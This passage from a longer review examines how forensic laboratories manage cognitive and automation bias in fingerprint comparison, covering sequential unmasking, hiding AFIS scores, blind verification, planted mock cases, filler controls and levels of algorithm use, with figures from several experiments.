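In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime scene sample before seeing a suspect's profile, a procedure they called sequential unmasking. Analysts could then revise their interpretation freely, provided they documented the changes. In a 2015 letter, *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson, Meissner and four colleagues thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but does not prevent it.

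Linear Sequential Unmasking limits how far examiners can change their first analysis of a mark after seeing the known print. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also have examiners rate their confidence in each feature at the start, for example as green (certain), yellow (less certain) or red (questionable). They could then revise red features fairly freely, but changing a green one might require a second examiner's review or be forbidden. The ratings would also give early warning of a mark with many doubtful features. Under the proposal, several examiners would analyse such a mark separately and agree on its features before anyone sees a known print.

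The Mayfield case shows that the choice of rule matters. Terry Green's five false minutiae were all additions, so a ban on deletions would not have prevented them. A confidence rule might have caught his changes to the points he had plotted before the search, but only if he had rated those points as certain.

In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to every kind of information an expert receives, under the name Linear Sequential Unmasking—Expanded (LSU-E). Experts still begin with the evidence itself, so a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. They then review the remaining information, starting with the items that are least biasing, most objective and most relevant, the three criteria listed in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues,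 2022) presents a worksheet for applying these criteria in casework.

The criteria conflict when the information is a similarity score. The score is relevant, and it is objective in the sense that the same software gives the same pair the same number each time. Both are reasons to show it early, but it can also bias the examiner, which is a reason to show it late. LSU-E helps a laboratory see this conflict, but someone still has to decide which criterion takes priority.

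### An AFIS search, step by step

A laboratory could apply the method to a fingerprint search like this:

1. The examiner analyses the mark with nothing else on the screen, plots its features, rates each one for confidence and decides whether the mark is good enough to compare. The system locks this record.
2. A colleague runs the search, so that the examiner does not see the ranked list.
3. The examiner receives the candidates' prints without names, ranks, scores or lines joining the paired minutiae, and records a decision on each print. Any feature that the examiner notices only after seeing a candidate's print gets its own colour.
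4. The system reveals the ranks and scores. The examiner may look again, but must record any change of mind and the reason for it.

When detectives supply a suspect's prints, an examiner can finish comparing them with the mark before any software runs. In a database search, the examiner has no prints to compare until the software has selected candidates, and knows that they were selected for their resemblance to the mark. Delaying the software's output can therefore fully protect the analysis of the mark from its influence, but only partly protect the comparison. The delay also does not make a close non-match easier to recognise.

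Automatic plotting can undermine even the first step, analysing the mark on its own, if the examiner starts by editing minutiae that the software has already plotted. The laboratory can avoid this by searching with the software's minutiae but hiding them until the examiner has plotted their own.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a system at the Dutch national police, managed by Riemen, that already does much of this. One examiner launches the search using the software's plotting and does not assess the result. A second examiner reviews the candidate list. If that examiner finds a likely match, two more examiners each carry out a full comparison. They colour-code the mark's features by confidence, and the system shows them the candidate's print only after they have locked their analysis. They mark anything they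 add later in blue to flag possible circular reasoning. Under this rule, Green's five false minutiae would probably have been marked in blue.

These precautions are strongest after an examiner has picked a candidate. While choosing, that examiner sees no names but still sees a score for each print on the list.

### Removing scores and shuffling the list

Gibb and Riemen write that the Dutch police are considering removing the score and shuffling the candidates. They are concerned about errors in both directions. A score can bias a comparison, and if 95% of matches are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. They say the change needs more research.

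Shuffling the candidate list would add relatively little time, because most searches find no match and the examiner then has to look at every candidate in either order. Suppose that a list has 20 candidates, that 95% of the matches are in first place with the rest spread evenly below, and that the examiner stops after finding a match. When the list contains a match, the examiner looks at an average of 1.5 candidates if the list is ranked and 10.5 if it is shuffled. If 22% of lists contain a match, as the Houston figures suggest, the average across all searches rises from about 15.9 candidates to 17.9, or 12%. Shuffling would add no comparisons in a laboratory that requires a decision on every candidate.

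The loss would be greater if examiners now only glance at the lower-ranked candidates and concentrate on the top few, but then the ranking already determines how carefully they examine each one.

A larger objection is that rank contains useful information. On the same assumptions, the first candidate has about a 21% chance of being the source, and each of the others has about a 0.06% chance. An examiner who never learns the rank cannot use this roughly 360-fold difference. Shuffling might also cause misses, although Dror and Wertheim could not separate its effect from the effect of lower scores.

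Most of this objection applies to hiding the rank permanently, not to delaying it. After recording a decision on all 20 prints, an examiner can learn that one of the rejected prints was ranked first with an exceptional score, and look at it again. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, stresses that the method is meant to put information in the best order, not to withhold it.

Information with no bearing on the comparison, such as a suspect's criminal record, should stay hidden throughout, as some evidence suggests that postponing it is not enough. In *Bias is persistent*, a preregistered experiment, 308 members of the public used tools for assessing criminal risk after receiving some information about the task. Putting the most relevant case information first did not protect them from the influence of irrelevant details. A follow-up article, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing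 as a debiasing strategy*, notes that not having the information is intuitively the most effective way to avoid being biased by it.

### When people judge first and then see wrong advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of software advice matters. Members of the public judged guilt from witness statements, a task very different from comparing prints or faces. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases. A supposed AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

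Half of the participants gave their own judgement and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or change. The others saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing its rating.

But the advantage did not last. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, the share giving an accurate answer fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step. The early judgements were better because the AI had not yet influenced them, and making one did not clearly protect people from that influence afterwards.

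Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, even though the statements pointed clearly one way. A fingerprint examiner faced with a contradictory score could similarly switch to "inconclusive". If the examiner had been right to exclude the candidate, this would leave an innocent person under suspicion, though it would not produce a false identification.

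The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a finer scale. When the AI was wrong, participants who had not yet seen its rating were again more accurate than those who had. After both groups had seen the rating, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were accurate in all three cases that the AI got wrong.

Judging first also delays good advice. In the first experiment, when the AI was right, people who had already seen its rating judged more accurately than those who had not. The second experiment found no significant difference between these groups in such cases.

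Agudo and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate.

### Advice on request

Kokje and colleagues studied a task closer to forensic work in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, published in February 2026. Members of the public in Germany judged pairs of male faces with the help of a real face recognition model, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong, but not how often.

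In the first experiment, 80 people saw the model's label immediately on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it on only 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same under both arrangements.

People seem to have asked for advice when they were unsure, and they followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically. Asking therefore did not protect them from wrong labels. They did better if they never asked on the pairs that the model got wrong, but they missed the benefit of many correct labels. So a button that reveals the score might not protect laboratory examiners on difficult comparisons, where wrong output is most likely to sway them.

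The second experiment, with 77 people, kept the label on screen and made only the similarity score optional. Participants asked for the score on 12.0% of pairs with a correct label and 19.9% of pairs with an incorrect one, which suggests they had some sense of when to doubt the label. But the scores did not significantly help them reject incorrect labels. When the label was correct, people who asked for the score were less accurate than those who did not. They may have asked mainly about pairs they found hard, so the score itself may not have caused the lower accuracy.

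### Advice only after a disagreement

The third experiment came closest to the rule that examiners should record their own judgement first. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the label on screen from the start, and 40 where they answered first and saw the label only if it differed from their answer. They could then change their answer.

With delayed advice, participants were right on 93.17% of pairs, compared with about 92.3% when they saw the AI's label immediately. The difference was not significant. The AI alone was right on 92.5%.

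People ended up agreeing with a wrong AI in 2.82% of decisions when they saw its label only if their first answer disagreed with it, compared with 2.12% when they saw the label at once. The delay appeared to reduce over-reliance considerably when counting only wrong labels that people saw and accepted, which fell from 2.12% to 0.9% of decisions. But in a further 1.92% of decisions under the delay, the person's first answer already matched the AI's wrong answer, so no label appeared and the error stood.

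Comparing 2.12% with 0.9% is therefore misleading. The first figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, while the second leaves them out because they never saw the advice. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right gives a fairer comparison:

| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
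| Final answer, advice only after disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |
| Answer with advice shown at once | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |

(Most of these figures follow from the published shares of each kind of decision.)

Delaying the AI's output helped people use correct advice but led to more errors when the advice was wrong. On pairs that the AI got wrong, participants in the delayed arrangement made errors in 37.6% of decisions, compared with 28.3% for people who saw the wrong label at once. Kokje and colleagues attribute the poorer result to the cases in which no warning appeared. Those cases made up 25.6% of the decisions, so they account for most of the errors but not for the whole difference between the arrangements. The remaining errors occurred when participants abandoned 31 right answers after the AI contradicted them. They kept the other 161, so they usually stood by a correct first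 judgement.

This comparison involves only nine pairs that the AI got wrong, and the participants were not examiners, so it does not establish that delayed advice is generally more harmful when it is wrong. It does show that accepting fewer warnings does not necessarily mean making fewer errors.

Missing shared errors could be a more serious problem in forensic work than in this experiment. A system that alerts examiners only when its result differs from theirs cannot catch an error they both make, and database searches select the wrong candidates most likely to produce such errors. If a system like this had scored Mayfield's print as a match, the FBI's examiners would have received no warning, and they might even have taken the lack of one as confirmation. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI for a second opinion and sending disagreements to an outside auditor or committee, but shared errors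 would not be sent for review because they produce no disagreement.

### Combining separate judgements

A laboratory can use a formula to combine the examiner's judgement with the software's, instead of asking the examiner to weigh the software's answer. O'Toole and colleagues reported in 2007 that this could make face comparison more accurate. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues obtained a perfect score by combining one facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's, and later results from Phillips and Jeckeln also suggest that combining them improves accuracy.

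In the simplest method, the examiner rates each pair on a scale from certainly different to certainly the same, the software's scores are converted to that scale, and the formula averages the two. Graded ratings allow a confident judgement to outweigh a doubtful one, whereas the labels "same" and "different" would cancel out.

Averaging works when the two make different mistakes. If a shadow makes two people's jaws look alike to an examiner but does not affect the software, the software's low score pulls the average back. If it misleads both, the average is wrong too. For an examiner and a program with the same sensitivity, d', and equally variable scores, the usual signal detection model gives

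combined d' = d' × √(2 / (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that each has a d' of 2 and is right 84% of the time when half of the pairs are mated:

| Correlation between errors | Combined d' | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 2.83 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 85% |
| 1 (identical) | 2.00 | 84% |

The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues gives some idea of how far human and software errors overlap. Participants' first answers were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right and 25.6% of those it got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, the participant and the AI would both have been wrong in about 30 of the 3,440 decisions, but both were wrong in 66. The errors were still partly independent, but much less so than multiplying the two error rates assumes.

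Averaging a strong judge with a weak one can also give a worse result than using the strong one alone. If their errors are unrelated, a plain average beats the better judge only when the weaker one's d' is more than about 41% of the stronger one's. For software with a d' of 4, averaging with a person whose d' is 1 lowers the result to about 3.5, while averaging with a person whose d' is 2.5 raises it to about 4.6. A laboratory could give the weaker judge less weight, but it would have to set the weights before looking at the case, using tests on pairs of known origin.

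Database searches make this harder. The software selects candidates for their high scores, so adding the same score to the examiner's judgement may contribute little. A second algorithm would add more if it made different mistakes, as in the Williams case, where only one of the two searches of the state database returned him.

The score also needs to be converted into a measure of the strength of evidence. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* explains that commercial AFIS scores serve mainly to select candidates, and presents data for a method that converts them into likelihood ratios. The ratios are intended as complementary information for examiners, especially those unsure of their conclusion. Offering a ratio mainly to unsure examiners has the same drawback as giving advice on request, because unsure people are the most likely to follow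 it. If examiners record a judgement first in every case, a laboratory can combine that judgement with the ratio without relying on examiners to resist the ratio's influence.

### What the examiner could say in court

An examiner normally testifies to a personal opinion, and the result of a formula is not one. Suppose an examiner records "inconclusive", the software produces a high likelihood ratio, and the formula's combination of the two strongly favours a common source. The examiner could not honestly present that result as his or her own identification. The report would need to give the examiner's conclusion, the software's result and the combined result separately, with evidence of how well the formula performed on similar material.

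Even that could mislead a jury, because the combined result already includes the examiner's judgement. Jurors who treated the two as separate evidence would count the judgement twice. Cross-examination would also be harder. A lawyer can ask an examiner to point to the ridges behind an opinion, but a weighted average depends partly on test data that the examiner may never have seen.

If a laboratory lets examiners revise their opinions after seeing the software's output, the defence can use the recorded first judgement to question them about any change. An examiner who moved from "inconclusive" to "identification" after seeing a score would have to explain what in the prints justified the change. That may be uncomfortable even when the change was right. In the face experiment, people who gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one were no more confident than people who were making an error.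 Examiners who expect to be criticised in court for every revision may stop making good ones, or may record a vague first judgement that is compatible with either conclusion. Requiring a definite conclusion and a confidence rating before the score appears would make such vagueness easier to spot.

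## Blind verification and hidden test items

In an ordinary case, nobody knows for certain who left the mark, so a laboratory cannot check an examiner's conclusion against a known answer. It can instead ask a second examiner to repeat the comparison, or slip in test items whose source it knows. The second comparison is most useful if that examiner does not know the first conclusion, and a test item is most useful if the examiner believes it is real casework.

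### What the second examiner must not see

In most laboratories, the verifying examiner has access to everything the first examiner did, including the conclusion, according to Wortman (2018) in *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications*. For six months, the US Army's crime laboratory used a different procedure for every comparison conclusion in its fingerprint casework:

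1. The first examiner analysed the mark, compared it with the known prints and reached a conclusion.
2. A second examiner received only the mark and those known prints, and could ask for relevant facts such as the surface the mark came from.
3. The second examiner repeated the analysis and comparison and reached a conclusion.
4. The two examiners compared conclusions and settled any difference under the laboratory's rules for conflicts.

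The laboratory withheld the first examiner's conclusion and annotations, the known person's connection with the case, and the fact that a print had come from an AFIS search. Annotations can reveal almost as much as the conclusion. A chart of 15 paired minutiae shows the verifier where to look and what to expect, and a doubtful minutia is easier to see once someone has circled it.

The software's rank and score should also be hidden from the verifier. A verifier who doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion may still see that the print ranked first with an exceptional score. If that score swayed the first examiner, it can sway the verifier in the same direction, and the file will then contain two opinions that rely on the same score. Any lines the software draws between paired minutiae should be hidden for the same reason.

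Hiding this information from the verifier achieves little if the laboratory verifies only identifications, because the verifier can then infer that a colleague has identified every pair that arrives. The laboratory has to send exclusions and inconclusive comparisons for verification too. Even then, a verifier who knows that most conclusions are identifications has some reason to expect one.

### How many errors get through

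The share of comparisons that end in a verified error is

surviving errors = first examiner's error rate × chance that the verifier repeats the error

The following rates are invented. Suppose the first examiner makes a false identification once in 100 comparisons:

| Verifier | Chance of repeating the error | Errors left in 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Blind, with unrelated errors | 1% | 1 |
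| Blind, but the same look-alike misleads both | 10% | 10 |
| Knows the first conclusion | 30% | 30 |

The second row multiplies two small error rates to get a figure near zero, which is valid only if the two examiners' errors are unrelated. People who argue for verification often have this calculation in mind. Hiding the first conclusion removes one reason for the examiners to agree on a wrong answer, but both still look at the same blurred mark and the same close non-match. In this example, blind verification cuts the surviving errors by two-thirds but still leaves ten times as many as in the second row.

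How often examiners make the same error depends on the kind of error. In the test by Hicklin and colleagues, some examiners made the same wrong exclusions but none made the same false identification, whereas many agencies in the Chinese proficiency test got each close non-match wrong.

### Experts who became more cautious

The 30% in the table is based on the assumption that verifiers drift towards the answer they have seen. The best-known experiment on this found a different effect among fingerprint experts. For *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen also received a worksheet and an official report that supposedly recorded an internationally recognised expert's conclusions in a real case. Another 12 received conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner,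 and 15 received none.

The specialists who saw a prior conclusion gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong answers than the control group. They were especially reluctant to make identifications. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, who followed wrong prompts much more readily. The students made 46 errors and the specialists made 4, though there were only twice as many students.

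So the prior conclusion influenced the specialists without leading them into error, but that influence was not necessarily harmless. A verifier who calls a true match "inconclusive" loses an identification that the first examiner got right. The specialists may also have suspected a trap, since they received six comparisons with the answers filled in. A busy verifier with a colleague's file has less reason to be suspicious.

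The larger *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) found the same retreat among working examiners. In the study, 109 examiners from 76 American agencies compared marks with known prints, and some of them then verified identifications made by other participants. In one condition, these verifiers saw a single earlier conclusion. In the other, which the researchers called biased, they saw two and gave a third opinion.

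| | One earlier conclusion | Two earlier conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct identification | 94.2% (487 of 517) | 73.0% (178 of 244) |
| Answered "inconclusive" instead | 2.9% | 20.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong identification | 0 of 15 | 3 of 85 |

Examiners were less willing to agree with a correct identification when it had an extra endorsement, which is hard to explain as simple deference. But the two conditions used different marks, and the second set may have been harder to judge in ways the researchers' difficulty ratings did not capture.

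Verifiers accepted a much smaller share of wrong identifications than the 30% in the invented example. But 35 of the 42 false identifications in the first part of the study looked like clerical slips, such as naming the left index finger instead of the right, and a verifier who compares the prints at all will catch most of those. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often verifiers endorse a close non-match. Neither condition was blind, so the study also did not test the effect of hiding the first conclusion.

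One of the study's smaller results supports having a second person verify identifications. When the researchers gave examiners their own earlier false identifications to verify, without telling them whose they were, the examiners repeated 5 of 16. Other examiners had endorsed none of 15, though both samples are very small.

In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013) found a similar lean towards caution at an earlier stage, when examiners decide whether a mark is good enough to compare. Examiners who knew that a colleague had called a mark unsuitable were more likely to call it unsuitable too, but knowing that a colleague had called it suitable made no such difference. The examiners did not know about the experiment, so suspicion of being tested cannot explain this result.

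Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006), often contrasted with Langenburg and colleagues, gave fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had earlier identified in casework, along with a story suggesting that the prints did not match. Most of the experts contradicted their own identifications. The effect was much stronger than the one Langenburg and colleagues found, and it shows that experts can abandon a conclusion they once gave to a court. In both studies, however, the experts moved away from identification. Neither study shows experts accepting a false match because somebody else had accepted it, which is what happened when John Massey verified the Mayfield identification.

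### Reviewers in real casework

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms casework, found evidence that verifiers go along with a colleague. Reviewers who knew the first examiner's conclusion disagreed with 12.5% of the proposed conclusions about the strength of the evidence, while blind reviewers disagreed with 42.3%. When examiners disagreed, the odds that an examiner's conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for those of higher status.

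These were real cases, so nobody can say which reviewers were right. Some of the extra disagreement must be noise, because two people rating the same evidence on a graded scale will often differ by one step. But a laboratory's 87.5% agreement after open review does not measure how often two examiners independently reach the same conclusion.

*Latent Fingerprint Processing* (Kelley, Murrie and colleagues, 2016), the most detailed public record of fingerprint verification, covers 2,536 cases and 12,363 marks from two years of work at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Of those marks, 5,430 were good enough to use, and examiners identified a source for 60% of them. The laboratory generally verified every decision in violent crimes but only the identifications in property crimes. A verifier who received a burglary case could therefore infer from the offence alone that the first examiner had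 made an identification.

Verification took place in 1,117 of the cases, and the two examiners agreed in 93% of them. The other 82 cases, with 132 disputed prints, went to consultation, in which the examiners went over the prints together. For 43 of those prints they were arguing about whether the mark was usable. The other 89 disputes, about the conclusion itself, ended like this:

| Outcome | Prints |
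|---|---|
| Exclusion became identification | 22 |
| Exclusion became inconclusive | 15 |
| Identification became inconclusive | 14 |
| Inconclusive became identification | 12 |
| Inconclusive became exclusion | 10 |
| No change | 16 |

Verification is usually defended as protection against false identifications, and here it led to the withdrawal of 14 identifications. It also led to 34 new ones, most of which had first been reported as exclusions. The laboratory did not verify exclusions in property cases, so any similar misses there went uncorrected. When a laboratory checks only identifications, verifiers can therefore infer the first examiner's conclusion, and missed matches are not caught.

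The verifier's view prevailed 72% of the time. Rairden, Garrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Resolving Latent Conflict* that if the examiners still could not agree, a supervisor or the whole section decided. Only eight cases got that far. Among the laboratory's 12 examiners, the share of disputed decisions that changed in consultation ranged from 33% to 95%. This could reflect skill, difficult cases or a willingness to give way, but these explanations cannot be told apart without known answers.

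Kelley and colleagues presented the data as a baseline for later changes, including blind verification. Since then, the fuller results from Houston have been on blind testing, in which the laboratory knows the correct answers.

### Mock cases in the workflow

American laboratories must give examiners proficiency tests, but the examiners know when they are taking one. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began mixing mock cases into its ordinary work, and the following year it announced an extension to fingerprints and DNA (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). The law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the programme now covers six disciplines. (*Daubert* is the Supreme Court ruling that tells federal judges to consider a method's error rate, a figure that most forensic methods lack.) The laboratory's quality staff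 make the evidence, invent a case around it and submit it by the normal route, so the test covers every step from intake to the final report.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 marks in 144 mock fingerprint cases. The examiners made no false identifications. They linked 33.0% of the marks to the right person, but did not link another 41.0% even though the true source was in the database.

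In only two of those misses, the examiner found no association even though the candidate list contained the true source, compared with about 124 correct identifications. In most of the others, the software had failed to return the right person, which fits CSAFE's figure for how seldom the source appeared in the top ten. A second examiner with the same list, blind or not, could not have found someone who wasn't on it. Planted marks can expose this kind of omission because the laboratory knows who should have been on the list.

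The absence of false identifications is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding none in 376 marks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Only 74 of the marks came from people who were not in the database, and a close non-match is most dangerous in those searches. The marks were also unusually clean. Examiners judged about 98% of them good enough to compare, versus 44% in the casework that Kelley and colleagues studied.

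Realistic tests are even harder to make for guns. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory, told Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that his staff were trying to make bullets that look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall, instead of "pretty bullets" from a shooting tank. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the case. The laboratory has given gift cards to examiners who spot a test, while those who mistake a real case for a test pay the director a dollar.

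Three of 11 firearm examiners detected mock items, which allowed an unplanned comparison. In a 2025 paper with Stout and others, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich reported that examiners who realised they were handling a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". If examiners avoid difficult decisions when they know they are being tested, declared tests will understate the error rate in casework, because most such studies do not count "inconclusive" as an error.

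The finding is disputed, and the journal has opened an investigation after complaints about the paper. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, calls the comparison between one laboratory's quality checks and national studies "apples to oranges". Stout himself says the pool of examiners is small and that the laboratory built the programme for quality control, not research. Examiners also did not detect tests at random, and the features that made an item look artificial, such as an old gun or odd damage, may have made it harder to compare. The paper's general claim remains plausible, but the 43.5% figure is based on only three examiners.

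An outside body can also submit the tests, so that the laboratory does not have to keep secrets from its own staff. In 2015 and 2016, under a university's supervision, the Dutch national police sent the Netherlands Forensic Institute 21 mock cartridge-case comparisons as real cases (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*).

### Known wrong samples among the candidates

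Mock cases test examiners occasionally, whereas the filler-control method includes a small test in every comparison. As in a police line-up, the examiner receives the mark with several known prints, one from the suspect and the rest, called fillers, from people who could not have left the mark. The examiner does not know which print is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows at once that the answer is wrong, but a false identification might never be discovered if the suspect's print were the only one provided.

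After a database search, a laboratory could use the method for verification. The second examiner would receive the first examiner's chosen candidate mixed with three fillers, without its rank or score. The fillers would have to resemble the mark about as closely as the candidate does, or the candidate would stand out. This would require a large collection of close non-matches from known donors, like the one Eldridge and colleagues assembled for training.

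The fillers also make it possible to estimate errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If three fillers and an innocent suspect all look equally like the mark, examiners who make a wrong match will, on average, pick the suspect once for every three times they pick a filler.

*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested the method on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students, nearly half of whom had no fingerprint training. Each participant judged eight marks, four of which matched the suspect's print. About half the participants compared each mark with the suspect's print alone. The others compared it with the suspect's print and three close non-matches, and learned of their mistake whenever they picked one of the non-matches.

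| | Undergraduates: suspect alone | Undergraduates: with fillers | Forensic students: suspect alone | Forensic students: with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Correctly answered "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

Fillers cut false matches to innocent suspects by about two-thirds, because examiners' mistaken matches went to fillers instead. When no print matched, undergraduates with fillers declared a match 73% of the time, twice as often as those who saw one print, but most of these matches were to a filler. A match to the suspect was therefore stronger evidence when fillers were used. Among undergraduates with fillers, such a match was 2.9 times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, compared with 1.9 times for those without fillers.

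Participants lost over a third of the true matches in one group and about a third in the other. A "no match" decision also became weaker evidence of innocence, so it would help a wrongly suspected person less.

The researchers had expected people to become less confident if they were often told about their mistakes. Instead, when fillers were included, confidence in match decisions exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments, compared with almost zero without fillers. The researchers suggest that fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks. Eight comparisons may also be too few to learn from.

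The 28 points need careful interpretation because they include confident choices of fillers, which a laboratory would catch. Among matches to the suspect made with over 90% confidence, undergraduates were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. The forensic students showed a similar gap, though it could have been due to chance. Fillers made people more overconfident overall, but the confident matches that would have reached a court were more reliable.

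Professionals may respond differently, and these students could not answer "inconclusive". In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners had that option. With fillers, they made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers. Errors were rare, but fillers occasionally revealed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The main drawback for experts was the loss of correct identifications, as it was when they saw other people's conclusions.

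Guyll and Madon propose a method meant to keep the test without making the comparison harder. A go-between gives the examiner two separate pairs, one from the case and one made up to resemble it. The go-between knows the correct answer for the made-up pair, and the examiner judges both pairs without knowing which is real. Nobody has yet tested this method, and it would double the number of comparisons.

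### Costs and objections

Blind verification takes longer because the verifier cannot skim a colleague's chart and has to start from the mark. A laboratory that now verifies only identifications would have about two-thirds more comparisons to verify if it began verifying every kind of conclusion, assuming Houston's mix of decisions. The Army laboratory's trial recorded both the time that blind verification took and the conflicts it produced, and other laboratories would need both measurements to judge whether it was worthwhile. Laboratories could save time by reserving blind verification for identifications that began with a database search, and mixing in enough exclusions that the verifier could not infer the first examiner's conclusion.

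Small laboratories may also run out of examiners who can give a blind opinion. A draft recommendation about conflicts listed a blind opinion from a third examiner as one option for settling a dispute between two others. In its replies to comments on the draft, AAFS noted that informal consultation risks "using up" the third examiner, who must not have heard the argument. In an earlier round of replies, AAFS said that its separate document on verification does not require all verification to be blind. Laboratories could share verifiers, since the work needs only images, and the examiners in Dror and Wertheim's experiments did comparisons by remote login.

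Some examiners object that a verifier who can't see the case file will make mistakes for lack of information. The Army procedure largely addresses this by letting the verifier ask what surface the mark was left on or what substance it was made in. The verifier doesn't need to know whose finger it is or where the software ranked it, because neither affects the features of the skin.

Practitioners also used to say that blind testing was practically impossible. Houston has shown that a large laboratory can do it, though not that every examiner will mistake the tests for casework. Running enough tests is harder. To show with 95% confidence that false identifications occur in fewer than one comparison in 1,000, a laboratory would need about 3,000 suitable tests without an error. At Houston's pace of 376 marks in two years, that would take about 16 years. Several laboratories could reach that number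 sooner by pooling their results, but only if they planted equally difficult material, including the close non-matches that a search of a large database returns.

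## Recording overrides, and the rules on human review

When an examiner and a program disagree, the examiner, a supervisor or a written rule about minimum scores may determine which answer goes into the report, depending on the laboratory. These disagreements can help a laboratory find out whether its examiners catch the software's mistakes, but a count of overrides alone is not enough.

### Six levels of algorithm use

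Swofford and Champod modelled their scale on the car industry's levels of self-driving. (The last column of this table is not part of their scale.)

| Level | Who decides first | Who prevails in a disagreement | Where automation bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No algorithm | Examiner | Examiner | Through the candidate list, if a search supplied the print |
| 1: Algorithm assistance | Examiner, who may then consult the software | Examiner | When an unsure examiner consults the software and changes the answer |
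| 2: Algorithm quality control | Examiner, who must then run the software | The laboratory's written procedure | When the examiner reconsiders after a conflict |
| 3: Algorithm-informed evaluation | Software, before the examiner forms an opinion | The laboratory's written procedure | Throughout the comparison |
| 4: Algorithm-dominated evaluation | Software; the examiner only checks that it suits the evidence and runs correctly | The laboratory's written procedure | When the examiner makes those checks |
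| 5: Algorithm only | Software | Software | When other people act on the report |

Swofford and Champod put laboratories that use an AFIS only for searching at Level 0, because the software has no substantive role in evaluating the evidence. By that definition, the FBI was at Level 0 when it misidentified Brandon Mayfield, although its software had selected him as a candidate. Automation bias can therefore still affect a laboratory at Level 0.

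At both Level 2 and Level 3, a conclusion needs the examiner's support and an output that meets the laboratory's criteria, such as a minimum score. The examiner forms an opinion before seeing the output only at Level 2, so only Level 2 gives the laboratory a judgement that the output could not have influenced. This early judgement is a useful record, but the experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that making it gives little protection against wrong output shown afterwards.

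Under Level 2, an examiner who knows the minimum score could mark extra, doubtful features until the comparison passes. To prevent this, a laboratory using a program like FRStat, which scores only the features the examiner has marked, would need to lock those features before the first run.

At Level 1, Swofford and Champod worry more about under-reliance, because nothing stops an examiner from wrongly dismissing an output that conflicts with their own opinion. But leaving the software optional can also encourage over-reliance. Kokje and colleagues found that volunteers followed advice more readily when they had to request it.

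Morrison's proposal to report a voice comparison system's output directly belongs at Level 4. For fingerprints, Swofford and Champod thought Level 5 was practical only for high-quality samples, such as full sets of prints, and that Level 2 or 3 was the best target for crime scene marks. They recommended starting with a short trial at Level 1 and moving up one level at a time as examiners gain experience and come to trust the output.

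The scale includes that last condition because it was designed to overcome examiners' reluctance to use algorithms, so growing trust counts as a sign of readiness. Trust is a poor test of whether examiners will notice errors, because in the face experiments people who trusted a system tended to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. A laboratory would do better to move up a level only after its examiners have shown that they can catch the software's mistakes.

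### What examiners and lawyers think of algorithms

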